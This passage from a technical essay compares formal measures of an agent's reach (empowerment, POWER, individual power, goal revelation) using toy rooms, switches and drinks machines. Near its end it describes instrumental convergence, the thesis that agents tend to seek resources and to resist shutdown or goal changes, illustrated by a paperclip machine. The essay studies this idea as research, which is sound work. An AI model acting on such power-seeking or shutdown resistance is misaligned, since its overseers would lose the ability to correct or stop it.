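Unreliable actions also weaken the guarantee. Suppose the four exits lead almost anywhere, and aiming for a place only raises the chance of reaching it from 25% to 32.5%. The average reward falls to a tenth of its earlier value, or 0.21. The information falls to about a hundredth, and the guarantee is only 0.007. When an agent has little control, its average reward shrinks in proportion to that control, but its information shrinks roughly with the square of it. Ji and colleagues likewise found in their tests that the bound was most informative when an agent had strong control over a few distinct outcomes.

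### Two sharp options or three blurred ones

A minimum for each of two situations isn't enough for an agent to determine which is better. Ji and colleagues compare a state where an agent can reach either of two places with certainty to a state where it can aim for any of three but sometimes ends up in the wrong one.

One agent has three options and reaches the place it aims for 80% of the time and each of the other two 10% of the time. Another agent has two options that always work. The first has 0.46 nats of empowerment and the second has 0.69. But if all rewards follow a standard normal distribution, the first has the higher average attainable utility, 0.59 against 0.56. POWER with uniform rewards also ranks the first agent higher, 0.675 against 0.667. An agent that seeks empowerment would therefore choose the state with less average attainable utility.

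The reversal depends on the exact numbers. In Ji and colleagues' version, the agent with three options succeeds about 77% of the time, and each state has its own reference distribution, which gives the rewards more variance where there are three places. If all rewards had the same variance, the agent with two options would come out slightly ahead, 0.56 to 0.55. Making the three-option agent slightly more reliable would bring the reversal back.

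The reversal happens because mistakes lower empowerment more than attainable utility, as in the room with two unreliable exits. Empowerment falls because mistakes make it harder to tell from the outcome which option the agent chose. But the agent still reaches the place it wants most of the time, and a wrong place is sometimes nearly as good.

### A thousand shades that look the same

Influence can also grow with almost no effect on attainable reward. The prisoner with a thousand shades of grey paint has about 10 bits of empowerment. Suppose that these shades all lie within a thousandth of the range from black to white, and that reward changes at most in proportion to the change in shade. If the full range is worth at most 1, the best available shade is worth at most 0.001 more than the worst. With a million shades in the same range, the prisoner would have about 20 bits but could still gain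 no more than 0.001 from the choice.

Ji and colleagues prove a general version of this for continuous environments. They fit any number of distinct destinations into a tiny region, so that empowerment has no upper limit, while keeping the difference in reward between any two destinations as small as they like. This doesn't contradict their bound, because the bound relies on every state having an independent reward, so two almost identical shades could differ in value as much as any other two states. That assumption may be reasonable for separate rooms, but it makes little sense for positions that are very close together.

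Adding noise, as Jung and colleagues did, limits empowerment. But the right amount of noise depends on how small a difference can matter to the agent, and that depends partly on its goals.

### Four restaurants with one kitchen

Being able to choose between distinct places can also add nothing to attainable utility when their rewards rise and fall together. Suppose four exits lead to four restaurants that share a kitchen, so the food is equally good in all of them. The agent still has 1.39 nats of empowerment, but it gains nothing by choosing between the restaurants.

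In a milder case, 99% of the variance in each restaurant's reward comes from the shared kitchen and 1% from its own cooks. The average reward in the earlier example then falls from 2.06 to 0.21, because the choice depends only on the part that differs between restaurants. Ji and colleagues show that the guaranteed minimum is multiplied by the square root of the smallest variance that the rewards have in any direction, relative to the even-handed case. A direction is a weighted comparison between states, such as how much better one restaurant is than another. The smallest variance here is 0.01, so the guarantee falls to a tenth, from 0.69 to 0.07.

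The total variance of the rewards can stay at any fixed level while empowerment grows without limit and the value of choosing remains zero. A person might care a great deal about the quality of the food but gain nothing from choosing the restaurant. For the same reason, an agent that seeks empowerment would give up a choice between two very different jobs for a choice between a hundred identical desks.

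One practical response is to decide in advance which differences count. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained agents to seek empowerment in Crafter, a survival game like Minecraft. They counted only influence over what the agent was carrying. If they had included its health, the agent could have gained empowerment by learning to control its exact health level, including by harming itself. With the restriction, agents learned to make tools and to build shelters at night, when enemies appeared. The agent could still use everything it observed to decide what to do, so the restriction affected only what it had a reason to influence.

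All of these results are attempts to infer reward from influence. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues do the opposite, showing that an agent must have a certain amount of influence to reliably attain many different goals.

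## Why an agent can have much influence and attain none of its goals

An agent that can attain any one of eight goals that rule each other out must be able to make at least eight different things happen, so it has at least 3 bits of empowerment. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues extend this observation to agents that succeed only some of the time. They also show that the converse is false, because an agent can have any amount of empowerment and still be unable to attain even one of the goals it might have.

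They study a person whom an AI assistant tries to help without knowing what the person wants. They use individual power, the score that Heitzig and Potham propose, to measure what the person can attain.

### Individual power

In this framework a goal is a set of states that the person would like the world to be in, such as being in place 3, or being in any warm place. For each goal $g$, the capability $C_g$ is the probability that the person would reach it if they pursued it, with a discount for delay. Working this out takes a model of how the person behaves, which can include habits and mistakes. Individual power combines the capabilities into one number:

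$$I_h = \log_2 \sum_g C_g^{\,\zeta}$$

The $h$ stands for "human", and $\zeta$ is a number greater than 1. In the room with $n$ exits, suppose there are $n$ goals, each to reach a different one of the $n$ places. If we ignore the discount, every capability is 1 and individual power is $\log_2 n$ bits, the same as empowerment. Once the person has gone through an exit, they satisfy one goal and can never reach the others, so individual power is 0 bits.

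Heitzig and Potham derive the formula from axioms. The labels of the goals must not matter, a better chance at any goal must increase power, and adding a goal that the person can't reach must change nothing. These and a few similar conditions lead to a sum in which each goal contributes separately. A delay that discounts every goal equally must not change which of two situations ranks higher, so each contribution must be a power of $C_g$. The logarithm makes power add up across unrelated activities. Someone with four options in one activity (2 bits) and eight in another (3 bits) has 32 combinations (5 bits).

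The exponent $\zeta$ expresses a preference for reliable options. Heitzig and Potham's *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), an earlier version of the work, compares a choice between two certain outcomes with a choice between two coin tosses. The coin tosses make four outcomes reachable, each with probability 1/2. With $\zeta = 1$, both choices would be worth 1 bit. With $\zeta = 2$, the certain outcomes are still worth 1 bit, but the coin tosses are worth $\log_2(4 \times \tfrac{1}{4}) = 0$ bits.

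Heitzig and Potham favour $\zeta = 2$, partly because it makes the scale symmetrical. If one of eight outcomes happens at random whatever the person does, individual power is −3 bits, the mirror image of the 3 bits that a free choice among the eight would give. This is a reason of convenience, and other exponents above 1 satisfy the axioms equally well. (Negative values can't occur in their main version, where every state has to satisfy at least one possible goal.)

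Turner and colleagues' POWER also measures how well an agent could do at many goals, but it assumes the agent acts optimally for each one, and it averages rewards instead of summing chances of success. The choice between summing and averaging matters when the list of goals changes. If a person can attain four goals with certainty, adding four unattainable ones halves their average success rate but leaves their individual power at 2 bits.

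The model of behaviour matters most when there are many options. Someone with a $\beta$ of 3 is about 20 times as likely to pick the right item on a menu as any particular wrong one. With eight items, they get what they want 74% of the time, and with $\zeta = 2$ their individual power is 2.1 bits. Their individual power peaks at 2.4 bits with 19 items. With 1,000 items, they succeed only 2% of the time and their individual power falls to −1.4 bits, although their empowerment rises to almost 10 bits. Heitzig and Potham find that individual power is highest when the menu has about $(e^\beta - 1)/(\zeta - 1)$ items.

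### From attaining goals to revealing them

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues connect attainment to influence through a quantity they call goal revelation. An observer considers $N$ possible goals for the person equally likely and watches what happens over a fixed period. Goal revelation is the mutual information between the goal $G$ and the trajectory $\tau$, the sequence of states the observer sees. It is at most $\log_2 N$ bits, the observer's initial uncertainty, and it is zero if the person would act the same way whatever they wanted.

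Their main theorem is a chain of inequalities:

$$B \;\le\; I(G;\tau) \;\le\; I(A \to \tau) \;\le\; \mathfrak{E}$$

Here $B$ is a minimum that depends on individual power, $I(G;\tau)$ is goal revelation, $I(A \to \tau)$ is the directed information from the person's actions to the trajectory, and $\mathfrak{E}$ is empowerment.

To get the minimum, let the observer guess the goal by looking at which goal the person attained. If the goals rule each other out, this guess is right at least as often as the person succeeds. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, then limits how uncertain the observer can still be. Some uncertainty remains about whether the guess is right, and if it is wrong, the goal could be any of the other $N-1$. Subtracting both parts from the initial uncertainty gives

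$$B = \log_2 N - h(\varepsilon) - \varepsilon \log_2 (N-1), \qquad \varepsilon = 1 - \frac{2^{I_h}}{N}$$

where $h(\varepsilon)$ is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability $\varepsilon$. With $\zeta = 1$ and no discount, $\varepsilon$ is the person's average failure rate. A larger $\zeta$ or a discount makes $\varepsilon$ larger, so the minimum is lower but still valid.

With four goals, for example, a person who succeeds half the time must reveal at least 0.21 bits about the goal. The minimum rises to 1.37 bits at a success rate of 90% and to the full 2 bits at 100%. The minimum is zero if the person succeeds a quarter of the time or less, because someone who ignored the goal could do as well.

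The next inequality gives directed information as an upper bound on revelation. Neither the assistant's behavior nor the environment's depends directly on the goal, so the goal can affect the trajectory only through the person's actions. The usual theorem for showing that the trajectory can't carry more information about the goal than about the actions applies only when the trajectory doesn't affect the actions. It doesn't apply here, because people react to what they see.

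For example, someone may hope for either sun or rain and say "good" if they get it. The weather alone is no evidence of which they hoped for, but anyone who sees the sun and hears "good" knows that they wanted sun. Knowing the action makes the goal and the weather informative about each other, even though neither influenced the other.

Directed information avoids this problem because it counts only what actions reveal about later states. Massey showed that it limits how much anyone can communicate over a channel with feedback. In *Directed Information*, Tsur, Sabag and colleagues (2026) place this result at the start of a large body of work on such channels. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues apply the same argument, treating the goal as the message.

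Directed information can exceed revelation because people's actions can vary in ways that have nothing to do with their goals. If someone goes upstairs for either tea or coffee, and tosses a coin to choose between two staircases, their actions determine 2 bits of the trajectory, but only 1 bit is about the drink. For a person who pursues each goal in a fixed way, directed information equals revelation.

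The last inequality holds because Ruiz-Serra and colleagues define empowerment as a maximum over all possible behaviour, including the person's actual behaviour. The gap can be very large even when the person does nothing wrong, because someone who pursues each of $N$ goals in a fixed way needs at most $\log_2 N$ bits of influence, however much the environment offers.

In the room with two exits that misfire 10% of the time, all four quantities are 0.53 bits if $\zeta = 1$. If a misfire instead leaves the person in the room, empowerment, revelation and directed information rise to 0.9 bits. The minimum stays at 0.53 bits because it depends only on how often the person succeeds.

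Only the converted quantity $B$ has to stay below empowerment. Individual power does not appear in the chain and can be higher than empowerment. In the room where misfires lead through the wrong exit, individual power is $\log_2(0.9 + 0.9)$, or 0.85 bits, and empowerment is 0.53 bits. Heitzig and Potham prove that individual power is never lower than empowerment if a perfectly rational person makes a single choice, the goals are the individual outcomes, and $\zeta = 1$.

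The chain also helps to diagnose failure. Revelation may be low because outcomes are too noisy to show what the person did, or because the person would do the same thing for many goals. If a hundred goals lead to only two kinds of behaviour, an observer can learn at most 1 bit about the goal. Since no two of the goals can be achieved together, the person's average success rate can't be more than 2%.

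### Four doors and seven switches

The chain gives no guarantee in the other direction. To show this, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe a hall with four doors and a board of seven switches. A person in the hall has three steps and four possible goals, one for getting into each room. At every step they can try a door, flip a switch or wait. The assistant decides whether the doors or the switches work.

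If the switches work, the person has eight distinguishable options at each step: the seven switches and doing nothing. Trying a locked door has the same result as doing nothing. There are $8^3 = 512$ trajectories over three steps, so empowerment is 9 bits. If the doors work, the person can enter any of the four rooms at any of the three steps and then stays there, or can remain in the hall throughout. That makes 13 trajectories, for an empowerment of 3.70 bits.

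| What works | Empowerment | Goal revelation | Chance of attaining each goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switches | 9 bits | 0 bits | 0% |
| Doors | 3.70 bits | 2 bits | 100% |

An assistant that maximizes the person's empowerment will therefore lock the doors and turn on the switches. A person who wants to enter room 2 will keep trying door 2, and nothing will happen. The trajectory is the same whichever room they want, so an observer can't learn from it which one that is. The person could use the switches to signal which room they want, which would raise revelation to as much as 2 bits, but the doors would still be locked.

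The result also holds for the original version of empowerment, which counts only final states rather than whole trajectories. In three steps the person can put the board into 64 different positions, so the switches give 6 bits. With working doors the person can end up in five places, which gives 2.32 bits.

Even with only two switches, the board would have 4.75 bits of empowerment over three steps, more than the doors. This is partly because the person can flip a switch at every step but can enter a room only once, so the gap grows with the number of steps. With 100 switches and ten steps, the board has 67 bits and the doors have 5.4.

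This assistant is an artificial example, but Ruiz-Serra and colleagues argue that real environments have the same imbalance. Almost any physical environment has far more details to influence than goals anyone might have. For example, people care whether a room is clean, not where each speck of dust is. Ji and colleagues addressed this in Crafter by counting only the agent's influence over what it was carrying. A similar rule could exclude the switches here, but only if the designer already knew that nobody cared about them.

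POWER can be wrong in the same way. Suppose every arrangement of the switches has its own independent reward between 0 and 1. When the switches work, a far-sighted person can choose the best of 128 arrangements, which gives a POWER of 0.99. When the doors work, they can choose the best of five places, which gives 0.83. POWER is higher for the doors only if the reward functions reflect that people care about the rooms. Individual power is correctly higher for the doors because its list of goals includes the four rooms and leaves out the switches.

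### Pressing "tea" and getting coffee

An assistant might try to avoid this failure by maximizing goal revelation instead. Revelation ignores the switches when they are unrelated to the person's goal, and it would favour the doors. But it measures only whether an outcome shows what the person wanted, not whether they got it.

For example, a drinks machine might have one button for tea and one for coffee. It delivers the right drink 90% of the time and nothing otherwise. If the person is equally likely to want tea or coffee, an observer who sees a drink learns which one the person wanted, and otherwise learns nothing. Goal revelation is therefore 0.9 bits.

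Now suppose someone swaps the wires. A person who wants tea still presses "tea", but gets coffee 90% of the time and never gets tea, so the success rate falls from 90% to 0%. An observer who knows about the swap can identify the goal as often as before, so revelation is still 0.9 bits. Empowerment also stays at 0.9 bits if the two buttons are the person's only actions. Only measures based on attainment change. The minimum $B$ falls from 0.53 bits to zero, and individual power falls to minus infinity, since it is now the logarithm of zero.

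Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that this holds for any number of goals. Revelation stays the same when we rearrange which outcome follows from pursuing which goal, just as a caller who always announces the wrong side of the coin still conveys a full bit. So no calculation based on revelation alone can guarantee that a person attains any goal.

In practice, a person who got the wrong drink would soon learn to press the other button, and their success rate would return to 90%. The example works only if the person keeps acting as before, which is unlikely with two buttons but more plausible with a keyboard whose keys someone has rearranged.

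Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2022), in *First Contact*, had already noticed that rearranging a keyboard doesn't change how much information a key press carries about the next character. They proposed to detect bad layouts through the user's behaviour, assuming that people give more erratic commands when an interface is confusing. Their score therefore adds a measure of how closely each command depends on the user's situation. They tested it on 540,000 recorded examples of people typing, playing games and controlling simulated robots. Its average rank correlation with success at the task was 0.43, and in each of five domains the interface with the highest score was also where people did best.

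This suggests that confusion shows in people's behavior, although a correlation of 0.43 makes behavior an imprecise indicator of it. Individual power doesn't depend on people becoming erratic, because a rewired interface directly lowers their success rate. However, it requires a list of goals and a model of how people would pursue each one.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also derive a minimum for revelation that a company could estimate from records of how people use its system, even if the goals overlap. Let $p$ be how often people attain the goal they were pursuing, and let $c$ be how often the outcome would satisfy a goal picked at random from the list. Then

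$$I(G;\tau) \;\ge\; p\log_2\frac{p}{c} + (1-p)\log_2\frac{1-p}{1-c}$$

They suggest using this to monitor how much power users keep as they come to depend on AI systems. They advise against training a system on it, because a system rewarded for its own measurements will corrupt them.

Even when used as a monitor, this measure can score a broken machine above a working one. For the working drinks machine, $p$ is 0.9 and $c$ is 0.45, so the minimum is 0.65 bits. For the machine with swapped wires, $p$ is 0 and $c$ is still 0.45, so the minimum is 0.86 bits. The second score is higher because never getting the right drink is further from chance than getting it 90% of the time. Anyone who uses this measure therefore also needs to check that people succeed more often than they would by chance.

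### Fifty thousand random situations

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues designed the hall and the drinks machine as extreme cases to make the measures differ. To compare them in less contrived conditions, they generated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. In every state, a person can choose one of eight actions, each of which leads to one of five outcomes with randomly drawn probabilities. Each outcome is a possible goal, and the person always takes the action most likely to achieve whichever goal they have.

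The inequalities held in all 50,000 states, as they must. On average, empowerment was 0.585 bits, revelation was 0.497 and the minimum from attainment was 0.274. Noise caused most of the loss of information about the goal. But in a third of the states, at least two goals had the same best action, so no observer could have told them apart.

The measures ranked the 50 states of an environment in similar but not identical orders. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues report rank correlations (Kendall's tau) of 0.75 between empowerment and revelation, 0.62 between revelation and the minimum, and 0.58 between empowerment and the minimum. A correlation of 0.75 means that two measures put about seven of every eight pairs of states in the same order, and 0.58 means about four of every five.

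They agreed less often about the best state. Empowerment and revelation were highest in the same state in 57.8% of the environments, and revelation and the minimum in 41.8%. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare this to a coin flip, which is a little harsh, since two random choices among 50 states would match only 2% of the time. Most of the disagreements were also small. The state with the highest minimum was, on average, at the 96th percentile for revelation.

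The correlation between empowerment and revelation fell as the environments grew, from 0.86 with three outcomes and four actions to 0.70 with eight outcomes and twelve actions. Even the largest environment is tiny compared with anything an AI assistant would face.

The simulation's design also favours agreement, as Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out. Every outcome is one of the person's possible goals, so none of their influence is useless, as it is with the board of switches. Pursuing a goal always makes it as likely as the environment allows, so no actions are scrambled. The simulated person also never makes a mistake, so extra actions can't overwhelm them as a menu of 1,000 items would. Adding irrelevant switches or swapped wires to these environments could reduce the agreement to zero.

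## How far these measures are free of assumptions about goals

In the hall with four doors and seven switches, empowerment was higher for the switches because the model had a separate state for every position of the board. If the model had represented the whole board as a single state, empowerment would have been higher for the doors. Every measure of reach depends on choices like this, made before any calculation. Some of these choices are explicitly about goals, while others introduce a view of what matters without mentioning goals.

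### A distribution that rewards only the dead end

POWER requires a distribution of reward functions. Turner and colleagues show how much depends on this choice by using a distribution with a single reward function, which gives 1 to a dead end and 0 to every other state. An agent in the dead end then collects 1 at every step, so POWER there is 1, the maximum. An agent in the house with a garden can't reach the dead end, so its POWER is 0. With independent uniform rewards, the house had higher POWER than the dead end, 2/3 compared with 1/2.

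Independent uniform rewards assume a particular population of goals, even though they treat every state alike and, for rewards between 0 and 1, have the most entropy of any distribution. In this population, practically no one is indifferent between any two states, and knowing how much someone values one state gives no clue about how much they value the others. Most human goals aren't like this. Someone who wants to be warm, for example, values all warm places equally.

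### Sensors and horizons

Empowerment uses no reward function, but it does need a sensor. Suppose the room with eight exits leads to four red places and four blue ones. With the same exits, empowerment is 3 bits if the sensor identifies each place, 1 bit if it shows only the colour, and zero if it shows only whether the agent is indoors.

An animal's body determines what it can sense, but a researcher who scores a person or a program has to decide which outcomes to record. In the Crafter experiments, the researchers recorded only what the agent was carrying. This was sensible because tools and materials are useful in that game, but it relied on knowing that they are.

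The choice of horizon also affects which states rank higher. If one room has two exits and another has a single door onto a corridor with eight exits, the first room has higher empowerment over one step (1 bit versus 0), but the second has higher empowerment over two steps (3 bits versus 1).

POWER has the same problem with its discount factor. With uniform rewards, it is 2/3 in the room with two exits. In the room with the corridor, it is $\frac{1}{2}(1-\gamma) + \frac{8}{9}\gamma$, because the agent must spend one step in the corridor before it reaches the best of eight places. The room with the corridor has more POWER only if $\gamma$ is above 3/7, or about 0.43. How much an agent values later rewards is part of its goals, so choosing a horizon or a discount factor makes an assumption about them.

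### A programming language that makes chess simple

Universal intelligence averages over every computable environment, but the weights depend on the choice of programming language, or reference machine. Switching languages changes the length of each environment's shortest program by at most a fixed number of bits, because a translator can run programs from one language in the other. Even a 10-bit difference changes an environment's weight by a factor of about a thousand.

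Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, proved that the right language can make any one environment decide almost the whole score. Take an environment that pays an agent for beating an ordinary chess player, choose a number $n$, and build a new language out of an old one:

1. The program "1" produces the chess environment.
2. A program that starts with between one and $n$ zeros, followed by a 1, runs forever and produces nothing.
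3. A program that starts with $n+1$ zeros runs whatever comes next as a program in the old language.

The chess environment now has a one-bit program, so its weight is 1/2. Every other environment needs at least $n+1$ extra bits, and their combined weight is less than $2^{-n}$. If $n$ is 10, an agent's universal intelligence is half of its chess score plus less than 0.001 from all other environments. Deep Blue, which scores very low by Legg and Hutter's reckoning, would come close to the highest possible score.

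*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that, even in an ordinary language, an agent's score depends almost entirely on the environments that can be described in 100 bits or fewer, although almost all environments need more. A few lucky early choices in simple environments can therefore count for more than skill in difficult ones. Hibbard adds that favouring short programs makes sense when they are explanations, since simpler explanations are better, but here the programs are questions put to the agent, and longer ones are harder.

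### An agent that never dares to try another exit

In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) obtain similar results for AIXI, the theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score if it uses the same language as the measure. They construct languages that make AIXI follow almost any policy, however foolish.

Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses an exit, and the policy is "always take exit 3". The new language gives nearly all the weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent takes exit 3 but gives no reward ever again once it takes any other exit. AIXI then keeps taking exit 3 as long as it expects more than a tiny reward there. It never discovers its mistake, because this environment looks the same as a normal one until the agent takes a different exit. Leike and Hutter call this a "dogmatic prior". In a task where the agent has to guess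 a sequence of bits, such a prior could make AIXI get only a third of them right, while random guessing would get about half.

The choice of language does much less harm in pure prediction, where it adds only a limited number of mistakes. This is because a forecaster learns the actual weather regardless of the forecast, while an agent that never opens a door doesn't learn what is behind it.

An AIXI with a dogmatic prior can score close to the minimum when the measure uses an ordinary language. Leike and Hutter also change the measure's language while leaving AIXI unchanged. Their language gives nearly all the weight to an environment where AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to full reward forever. AIXI then scores almost 0, while many simple agents score almost 1. For any computable policy, including "do nothing", there is some language in which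 it gets nearly the highest score. If rewards count only for a fixed number of steps, there is also a language in which all policies score the same. It gives equal weight to every possible way of scrambling the agent's actions, so on average the agent's choices make no difference. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

Legg and Hutter acknowledged that changing the reference machine could alter how agents compare, but they found that the order of some simple agents changed little across natural choices of machine. The languages in these proofs do look contrived, but "natural" is hard to define. Leike and Hutter describe Markus Müller's attempt to rank machines by how easily they simulate one another, which failed because the calculation has no stable solution.

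Another option is to accept only languages with short translations to and from a trusted one, but then someone has to choose the trusted language. The requirement also may not exclude much. A language that makes AIXI stick to a policy whenever it expects more than a thousandth of the maximum reward needs only about 10 extra bits to run programs from the trusted language. The translation in the other direction is longer, but the part that depends on the policy is short if the policy is simple, such as "always take exit 3".

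Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, suggests choosing the machine by a criterion such as having the fewest internal states. The 2008 paper proposed an ordinary programming language with built-in arithmetic, because its short programs would tend to resemble the physical world. That seems reasonable, but it makes the measure depend on what our world is like.

Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. Hibbard considers finite environments that never return to the same state, and gives equal weight to all those with the same number of states. Every agent then gets the same score, the average of the possible rewards, because for any state and action, equally many environments give each possible reward. Since no state recurs, an agent can't use past rewards to predict future ones.

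A useful measure has to give more weight to environments with some pattern to them. Each environment includes its own rule for assigning rewards, so giving simple environments more weight also favours goals that are easy to express in the chosen language.

### One café or two tables

POWER and empowerment are both defined over a list of states, and the same world can be described by different lists. Suppose a room's only exit leads to a café, where the agent then stays. If the café is listed as one state, the agent has no choice, so POWER with independent uniform rewards is 1/2 and empowerment is zero.

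A more detailed model might divide the café into two states, a table by the window and a table by the door. The agent can walk straight to either table and stay there. Both models are valid, since in both the present state is enough to predict what comes next. But in the more detailed model the agent can choose the better of two independent rewards, so POWER rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Empowerment rises from 0 to 1 bit.

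Extra detail can also reverse a comparison. The table below compares the room that leads to the café with a room that has two exits, one to a library and one to a swimming pool.

| Description | Café room | Library and pool room |
|---|---|---|
| Each place is one state | POWER 0.50, 0 bits | POWER 0.67, 1 bit |
| Only the café is divided into four | POWER 0.80, 2 bits | POWER 0.67, 1 bit |
| Every place is divided into four | POWER 0.80, 2 bits | POWER 0.89, 3 bits |

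If every place gets the same amount of extra detail, the rooms stay in the same order. The gap in empowerment stays at 1 bit, while the gap in POWER shrinks from 0.17 to 0.09. If only the café gets extra detail, both measures rank the café room higher. Models are often uneven like this because people tend to add detail where they think it matters.

POWER rises because the population of goals has changed along with the list of states. A reward function can't assign the two tables different rewards when the café is one state, but practically every reward function does when the tables are separate states with independent rewards. If both tables always had the same reward, POWER would stay at 1/2. Empowerment rises because the sensor now distinguishes between the tables. Both increases also depend on the agent being able to choose its table. If a waiter seated it at random, POWER would still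 be 1/2 and empowerment would still be zero.

### Splitting a state without changing the total reward

Ji and colleagues partly answer this problem. In their theorem on empowerment and average reward, each state's reward has a variance of $1/b$, where $b$ is the state's reference weight. Suppose there are two states, each with a reference weight of 1/2, so that each state's reward has a variance of 2. If an agent spends all its time in one of them, its average reward also has a variance of 2.

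Splitting each place into two halves gives each half a weight of 1/4 and a variance of 4. If the agent divides its time equally between the halves of its place, its average reward still has a variance of 2, because averaging two independent rewards halves the variance. If every state had a variance of 1 instead, the split would reduce the variance of the agent's average reward from 1 to 1/2.

This works because the agent always spends the same proportion of its time in each half. It doesn't help with the café, where the agent can choose its table. If we consider only the café and give it a weight of 1, its reward as a single state averages zero. If we split it into two tables, each table's reward has a variance of 2, and the better one averages 0.80. With a variance of 1, the better one would average only 0.56. The adjustment therefore makes the problem worse when the agent can choose between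 the new states.

The adjustment also requires someone to choose a weight for each place. Suppose we divide one of the two places in half and give all three resulting states equal weight. The average reward then has a variance of 3 for an agent that stays in the undivided place, but 1.5 for an agent that splits its time evenly between the two halves. To keep both variances at 2, the halves have to share the weight of the original place, so the weights must come from the less detailed description.

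A distribution that gives similar rewards to similar states would help more, as it did with the prisoner's shades of grey. But someone would have to decide which states are similar. Two tables a metre apart are almost the same to someone who just wants coffee, but very different to someone who wants to sit in the sun.

### A vote over rearranged rewards

Turner and colleagues try to avoid relying on any single distribution of rewards. They take a distribution and rearrange which states get which rewards. The distribution's orbit is the set of all distributions they can produce this way, including the original.

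For example, suppose an environment consists of a dead end, a house and a garden, and the distribution rewards only the dead end. The distribution's orbit has three members, each of which rewards a different state. Turner and colleagues compare the POWER of two states under every member of the orbit and count how many members give each state more POWER. The dead end has more POWER than the house only under the member that rewards the dead end. The house has more under the other two, because an agent there can stay inside or move to the garden permanently. The house therefore has more POWER under most of the orbit, although the original distribution favoured the dead end.

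If every state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, rearranging the rewards among states leaves the joint distribution unchanged. The orbit then has only one member, so the vote is a single comparison of POWER under that distribution.

By their Proposition 6.6, a state can't lose such a vote if its options include a copy of the other state's options and rewards stay within fixed limits. This holds whatever distribution the orbit starts from. An option here is a pattern of visits to states over time, and dominated options don't matter.

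In the earlier house example, an agent that starts in the restricted house has to leave the garden after one step, so it can either stay inside or alternate between house and garden. An agent that starts in the open house can also stay in the garden. Swapping the two houses with each other, and the two gardens with each other, turns both options of the restricted house into options of the open one.

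To see why the open house can't do worse in this comparison, let $\mathcal{D}$ be any distribution under which the restricted house has more POWER. Let $\mathcal{D}'$ be the distribution we get from $\mathcal{D}$ by swapping the two houses' rewards with each other and the two gardens' rewards with each other.

1. The open house has at least as much POWER under $\mathcal{D}'$ as the restricted house had under $\mathcal{D}$, because it offers a copy of every option with the same rewards.
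2. The restricted house has at most as much POWER under $\mathcal{D}'$ as the open house had under $\mathcal{D}$. Each of its options now yields what the copy of that option used to yield at the open house, which also had one option more.
3. Together, these facts give
$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}'}(\text{open}) \ge \text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(\text{restricted}) > \text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(\text{open}) \ge \text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}'}(\text{restricted}),$$
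so $\mathcal{D}'$ is a vote for the open house.
4. Making the same swap again turns $\mathcal{D}'$ back into $\mathcal{D}$, so two different distributions can't produce the same $\mathcal{D}'$. Every vote for the restricted house is therefore matched by a separate vote for the open house. (Mathematicians call this kind of matching an injection.)

The open house may still only tie with the restricted one if the orbit consists of distributions that each reward a single state. Each house then has the higher POWER under two distributions, the one that rewards the house itself and the one that rewards its garden. Counting distributions this way ignores how large the differences in POWER are. With $\gamma$ at 0.95, a reward in the open garden gives the open house a POWER of 1, while a reward in the restricted garden gives the restricted house only about 0.51. Under independent uniform rewards,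 the open house does have the higher POWER, at 0.67 compared with 0.59.

This result is much more general than a calculation for one distribution, and it applies even when the distribution contains a single known reward function. However, many pairs of states don't meet the condition, and irregular randomness in an environment can prevent an exact copy. The condition is easier to meet for an agent that cares only about its long-run average reward, because Turner and colleagues then need to compare only the places and cycles where the agent can end up, not how it gets there.

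The vote also weights every member of the orbit equally. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some members may be more likely in practice, since designers try to write good reward functions and don't assign rewards to states at random.

The vote still depends on how the model divides the world into states. Suppose each reward is for a single state. If each place is one state, the room that leads to the library and the pool beats the café room 2–1. If the model divides only the café into four tables, the café room wins 4–2. Like the vote, the proposition now favours the café room, because a choice of four tables includes a copy of the choice between a library and a pool. The proof is valid in both models because it treats any two states as interchangeable, even a library and a table.

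## Whether most goals lead agents to seek more reach

Even if an agent could do well at many goals from a certain position, an agent with one of those goals won't necessarily try to get there. The thesis of instrumental convergence, which Stephen Omohundro put forward in 2008 and Nick Bostrom developed in 2012, is close to the claim that it will. Bostrom argues that some intermediate steps would help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, and predicts from this that many intelligent agents will probably take them. The usual examples include staying alive, gathering resources and stopping anyone from changing one's goals. A machine whose goal is to make paperclips would make fewer of them if someone switched it off or gave it a different goal.

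Some AI researchers reply that this worry comes from imagining machines as people, and that a machine need not have a human desire for power. Turner and colleagues tried to clarify the dispute without appealing to instincts, by asking what the best policies look like across many reward functions in a given environment.

### Average score and first place

POWER doesn't directly show whether most goals lead agents to seek more reach, because it is an average over goals. Suppose an agent has one of three equally likely goals. One option is worth 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1 under the three goals, and another is worth 0.4, 0.4 and 0.9. The second has the higher average, 0.57 compared with 0.37, but the first is the better choice for two of the three goals. To predict what an agent will do, we need to know how often each option is the best choice across the possible goals.

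Turner and colleagues call this optimality probability. It is the chance that an action is optimal when the reward function is drawn at random:

$$\mathbb{P}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,a,\gamma) = \Pr_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\text{some optimal policy for } R \text{ takes action } a \text{ in state } s\right]$$

For example, an agent in a hall can enter a library and stay there, or enter a corridor that leads to a café and a swimming pool, where it can also stay. Each place's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. An agent that cares only about the next step compares the library with the corridor, so each is optimal for half of goals. An agent that looks far ahead compares the three places where it can stay. The library is the best of these for a third of goals, so the corridor is optimal for the other two thirds. For any discount factor $\gamma$, the corridor's optimality probability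 is $\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\gamma}{6}$. The corridor also has more POWER than the library, 2/3 compared with 1/2, so the two measures agree in this example.

### When more options win

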